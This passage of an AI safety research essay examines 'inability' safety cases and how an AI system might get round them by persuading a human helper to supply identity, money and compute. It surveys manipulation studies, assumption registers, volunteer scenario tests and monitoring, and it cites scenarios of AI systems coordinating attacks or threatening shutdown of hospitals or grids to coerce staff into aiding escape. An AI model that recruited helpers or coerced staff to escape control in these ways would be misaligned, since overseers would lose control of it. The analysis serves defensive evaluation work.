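The developer can instead add a fifth claim to the example, that the system cannot persuade anyone to become its helper. If this is true and the system has no other way to get one, the reachable-set procedure stops at once and the argument works. The evidence for it has to come from tests of what people do, since changes in attitude predict behaviour poorly.

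*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed published test of this kind, with nine studies of 10,101 people in total in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering people towards a particular investment. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

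The results varied by subject. In the policy studies, the model got more people to agree to sign a petition than the cards did, but the number who donated part of their bonus to a non-profit did not differ significantly. In the finance studies, the model got more people to stake a bonus on an investment. In the health studies, it had no significant effect on either behaviour measured. A developer who had tested only political donations might have concluded that the model could not influence what people do with their money.

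Location mattered as well. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States.

The cards are a demanding comparison for showing that a model is persuasive, which makes them a lenient one for a developer who wants to show that it isn't. Leaflets raise money, so a model that does no better than a slanted leaflet may still be able to raise money.

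Assessments need to measure people's behaviour directly, because counting a model's manipulative tactics doesn't reliably show how much it influences them. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative tactic when researchers told it to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on participants. Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion. A developer could therefore train a model to manipulate less without reducing its ability to persuade someone to help it.

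The larger difficulty is that a single helper would make the fifth claim false. If 3,000 test conversations produced no helper, the evaluators could be fairly confident that the success rate was below 1 in 1,000. But at a rate just below that, a system would still find almost a thousand helpers in a million conversations. The developer can more easily defend a claim about quantity, such as "the system could not raise $1 million in a month", although one rich donor could still make it false.

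### Keeping a register of assumptions

A register lists the assumptions behind every claim in one place, so that reviewers can compare them. Barrett and colleagues' paper on confidence in safety cases includes this kind of comparison in a checklist for inability arguments. One item, "Safety Case Interaction", covers whether the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible. In their example, the developer compares the safety case for an AI system with the one for the infrastructure around it.

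Read literally, that question would not expose the fault in the four-claim example. The four claims are compatible, since all of them are true.

Aircraft engineers have a fuller procedure. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) proposes dividing the safety case for an aircraft's shared computers into modules, so that engineers can replace one part of the system without re-examining the whole argument. Engineers record for each module what it shows, the evidence and assumptions it uses, and the claims it needs other modules to support.

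Engineers combine two modules by matching claims that need support in one with claims established in the other. They then check that the modules' evidence and assumptions are consistent and that every cross-reference leads to something that exists. They record the agreed relationship in a contract between the modules.

The matching step would expose the fault:

| Claim | What it assumes is missing | What supports the assumption |
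|---|---|---|
| The system cannot do serious harm without compute | Compute | The claim about compute |
| It cannot get compute without money and an identity | Money or an identity | The claims about money and identity |
| It cannot get money without an identity | An identity | The claim about identity |
| It cannot get an identity without a helper | A helper | Nothing |

The consistency check would catch a different mistake, in which teams make contradictory claims about the same system. For example, the sales team might write that the system has a verified identity for signing contracts, while the safety team writes that it has none. Each team may have argued carefully, but both claims cannot be true.

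Kelly warns that consistency is harder to establish than to demand. Evidence in one module may rest on an unstated assumption that two parts of a system are independent, while another module describes a link between them. A risk estimate that multiplies the failure rates of an engineer, an accountant and an analyst has this problem if a design document shows the same AI system talking to all three. Kelly cites the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the danger of undeclared assumptions. Its engineers reused software from an earlier rocket with a different flight path, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

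*Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, describes further difficulties found in an industrial trial of Kelly's method on an aircraft system. The contracts were originally tables, and the engineers struggled to fit the necessary information into them. The tables also had no place for the reasoning that connected one module's claim to another's, so the team replaced them with diagrams.

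Fenn and colleagues also concluded that the assumptions of modules from different teams will almost never match word for word. Reviewers have to judge whether the assumptions could all be true at once and whether the supporting claim is strong enough in the circumstances where the other module relies on it. Fenn and colleagues described this as a known and complex problem that needed more work.

Modules also need a system with fairly separate parts. Bate and Kelly (2003) write that engineers must design the system with properties such as independence in mind. An AI developer can put two projects on separate servers, but if the same administrator manages both, an AI that persuades the administrator may be able to cross from one to the other.

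The method has nonetheless been applied to AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes building safety cases as networks of reusable modules, and *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) assigns a separate module to each guarantee that a part of the system makes. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, however, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find significant limitations in what AI safety researchers have produced by borrowing from older industries.

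A register is especially useful when outside conditions change. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment provider that changes its access policy. Because the safety argument records which conditions each guarantee relies on, the developer can trace the change to every guarantee it affects. If advocates persuaded a cloud provider to drop its identity check, a developer with a register could identify that same day which claims needed reassessment.

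A register can also show which resources deserve the most attention. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that evaluators should count access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because it can lead to several others. A register would show that many claims assume the AI lacks this access, and a single test of that assumption would bear on all of them.

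This is probably the cheapest of the five approaches, since it needs no participants or laboratory. But reviewers can check only the assumptions someone has written down, and a long, tidy register may make them more confident than they should be. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend explicitly asking some reviewers, including outsiders, to look for gaps. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. In the four-claim example, such a reviewer might ask who the system talks to.

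### Running whole scenarios with volunteers

In a whole-scenario test, volunteers might play the staff of a small company for several weeks. Some would hold passwords or budgets, and others would approve requests. The AI system would work with them on a task that needed more resources than the system had. The evaluators would use mock accounts and isolated servers, so that nothing the system gained would work outside the test.

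In the four-claim example, the evaluators would see whether each step leads to the next. The system might persuade a helper to pass the identity check and open an account, or the helper might become suspicious when asked for money. The evaluators would also see whether a tricked employee warns the others or makes them more trusting. Estimates of the chance that several barriers fail together depend on how employees affect one another, which separate tests of each employee can't measure.

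The test needs stakes that participants believe are real, but it should not harm them. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers cannot defend causing participants real harm. They let people believe they were giving up part of a bonus, but invented the organisations that would receive it. An ethics committee supervised the work, and afterwards every participant saw a video explaining the study and took a compulsory quiz on it. An evaluator could similarly pay volunteers a bonus for protecting a password, so that they would lose money by handing it over.

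Consent is harder to reconcile with realism, because people who know exactly what the system will try may not react as they would at work. Recent studies have handled this in different ways:

- In their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent without telling participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They did not ask participants to guess either, because the question could have affected later conversations.
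- *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) told people that they would talk to a chatbot that mimics human behaviour but kept its conversational strategies secret. The researchers revealed these in stages during an interview, and participants could then withdraw their data.
- *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) disclosed that the partner was an AI and warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. Participants who had been exposed to potentially false claims went through a corrective debriefing before they left.
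- *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, and asked the rest to imagine themselves in hypothetical situations.

Each precaution protects participants but may also change the result. A warning could make volunteers more suspicious than real employees, while hypothetical stakes could make them more careless. Excluding people with health conditions is the right choice for many experiments, but those people will encounter a system in public use, and some may be easier to manipulate. For an inability claim, precautions that make persuasion harder are more worrying because they could make a dangerous system look safe.

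Each run takes so long that there will be few of them. Even if a system failed in all 20 independent runs, its true success rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing whole scenarios is therefore better for discovering how claims fail together than for showing that they rarely do.

### Monitoring after release

The developer can also choose observable signs that an assumption has failed and decide in advance what to do if one appears. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires such measures, which it calls safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes them as a systematic way to gather potential violations of the claims in a safety case. A dynamic safety case is one that the developer keeps revising in response to such evidence.

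In the four-claim example, the developer could watch for new cloud accounts, for payments the system controls, or for users who pass identity checks on its behalf. An alert about a cloud account would come late, because by then the system would already have a helper, an identity and money. It would be best to look at the start of the chain, but a friendly conversation with a future helper may look like any other friendly conversation.

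How well this works depends on whether the developer notices failed attempts before one succeeds. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer who withdraws all its AI systems after catching one clear attempt to cause a catastrophe. If attempts are independent and continue until one succeeds or the developer catches one, the probability that the system succeeds first is:

P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)]

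Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to recruit a helper has a 1% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 4% chance of alerting the developer. A system that keeps trying then has a 20% chance of getting a helper before the developer reacts. If the chance of an alert rose to 19%, this would fall to 5%. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the system some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds, because it may learn from unnoticed failures.

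The developer can also use monitoring data to decide when to repeat the other assessments. Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues generally agreed that reviews should follow changes in the evidence, not just a fixed schedule. Possible triggers include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a core assumption. The experts discussed sources of evidence including incident databases, reports on attackers and records of how people use a model.

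Those records cover only part of what happens, because a user can meet the system on the developer's website and then help it by phone, in a bank or through another company's service. The absence of alerts may mean that the system is harmless or that the developer is monitoring the wrong place. A developer that has published the model for anyone to run may see nothing and cannot withdraw the copies.

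### Combining the results in a risk model

The five approaches produce different kinds of evidence, which a risk model can combine. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* breaks a scenario into steps and estimates how AI changes each one. It also notes that a capability may cause little concern alone but more when the system has another capability or affordance. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly proposes thresholds that account for a system's abilities, its surroundings and the resulting harm.

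For the four-claim example, an analyst could use persuasion tests to estimate the chance that the AI recruits a helper, whole scenarios to estimate the chance of each later step, and a test that gives the AI compute to estimate the chance of harm. The analyst would need to estimate each chance assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

Two problems remain. Jackson and colleagues note that ordinary Bayesian networks cannot represent feedback loops, and resources often form such loops. For example, a helper may bring in money that pays for more helpers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that researchers still need better methods for combining usage data, incident reports and the results of different tests.

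Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking a step one route requires lowers the risk from that route, but that analysts must look at other routes and shared weaknesses before judging the total risk. Their framework is conceptual and gives no probabilities.

### Interacting AI systems and interacting resources

Clymer and colleagues describe a step similar to joint assessment, in which a developer looks for harm from interactions within an AI deployment. The developer lists harmful strategies that are easier for a group of AI systems than for one, estimates whether the systems could carry them out, and then asks whether they would be likely to try.

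Clymer and colleagues give an example in which many systems launch cyberattacks at the same moment, before the developer has time to respond. They also describe systems that could not design a biological weapon individually but do so by sharing insights. They suggest measuring the effect of systems working together by comparing the quality of the research that 10, 100 and 1,000 systems produce.

But the step covers combinations of AI systems, not combinations of resources. Clymer and colleagues' definition of a deployment includes people such as contractors who review suspicious outputs, but a stranger who becomes the system's helper is part of the surroundings. In the four-claim example, a developer could therefore complete the step correctly and still miss that a helper could provide compute.

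One strategy comes closer to persuasion. AI systems that run hospitals or power grids might threaten to stop working unless the developer's staff help them escape. The staff would then supply the missing access, though under threat.

The procedure would need only a small change to cover resources. The developer would list the harmful strategies that become easier with several resources, then test the system with those resources. The evaluators could compare budgets of $100, $10,000 and $1 million instead of 10, 100 and 1,000 AI systems.

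### Objections to joint assessment

Four resources can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and ten resources in 1,024. If each combination needed its own test, joint assessment would soon become impractical.

Evaluators usually won't need to test all 16 combinations of the four resources. If extra resources never make a system less able, a system that fails with all four would also fail with any smaller set, so one test is enough. If the system succeeds with all four, evaluators can remove the resources one at a time, returning any that it needs to succeed. After four more tests, they would have a set in which every resource is necessary.

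There may be more than one such set. Suppose that every step in the four-claim example works and that the system can use its existing resources to get more. Evaluators will find that compute alone is enough if they try removing it last, or that a helper alone is enough if they try removing the helper last. The developer needs to know about both sets.

It is reasonable to assume that extra resources never hurt, because a system can leave money unspent, but this assumption can fail in practice. An agent with many tools may choose the wrong one, a large payment may attract a bank's attention, and a second helper may report the first. Evaluators should therefore test some smaller sets of resources too, starting with those on the likely route. In the four-claim example, the route from no resources to compute includes only five of the 16 sets.

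A developer may also object that generous tests make inability impossible to prove, since almost any capable system might look dangerous if given $100 million and a hundred obedient scientists. Tests should still grant some resources, but this is a good reason to limit them to what the system or its user could realistically obtain, and to compare the result with what people could do without the system.

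If the system still succeeds with a realistic grant, the developer needs another kind of safety argument, as OpenAI now does for cybersecurity. The conditional claims are still useful because they show what a control argument has to protect. In the four-claim example, the developer could require two people to approve any new compute and have a red team try to persuade both to approve it.

Arguments from control and trustworthiness may fail too. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues expected that showing advanced systems to be trustworthy would probably take fundamental research advances. A developer who cannot show inability, control or trustworthiness has no safety case, and choosing an easier inability test would only hide the lack of one.

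Persuasion tests add nothing to an unconditional inability claim if the other tests already give the system at least as much as persuasion could realistically supply. Suppose evaluators test whether a system can make a biological weapon, and give it money, a verified identity and a trained technician. If it fails, whether it could have talked people into providing those things makes no difference to the claim that it can't make the weapon.

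The argument for dropping a persuasion test does not apply to conditional claims. If the developer says that the system is harmless because it has no technician, no test has given it one, and the claim depends on whether the system can recruit one. Before dropping a persuasion test, the developer can check the register for any resource that a claim assumes is missing, that people could supply, and that no test has provided.
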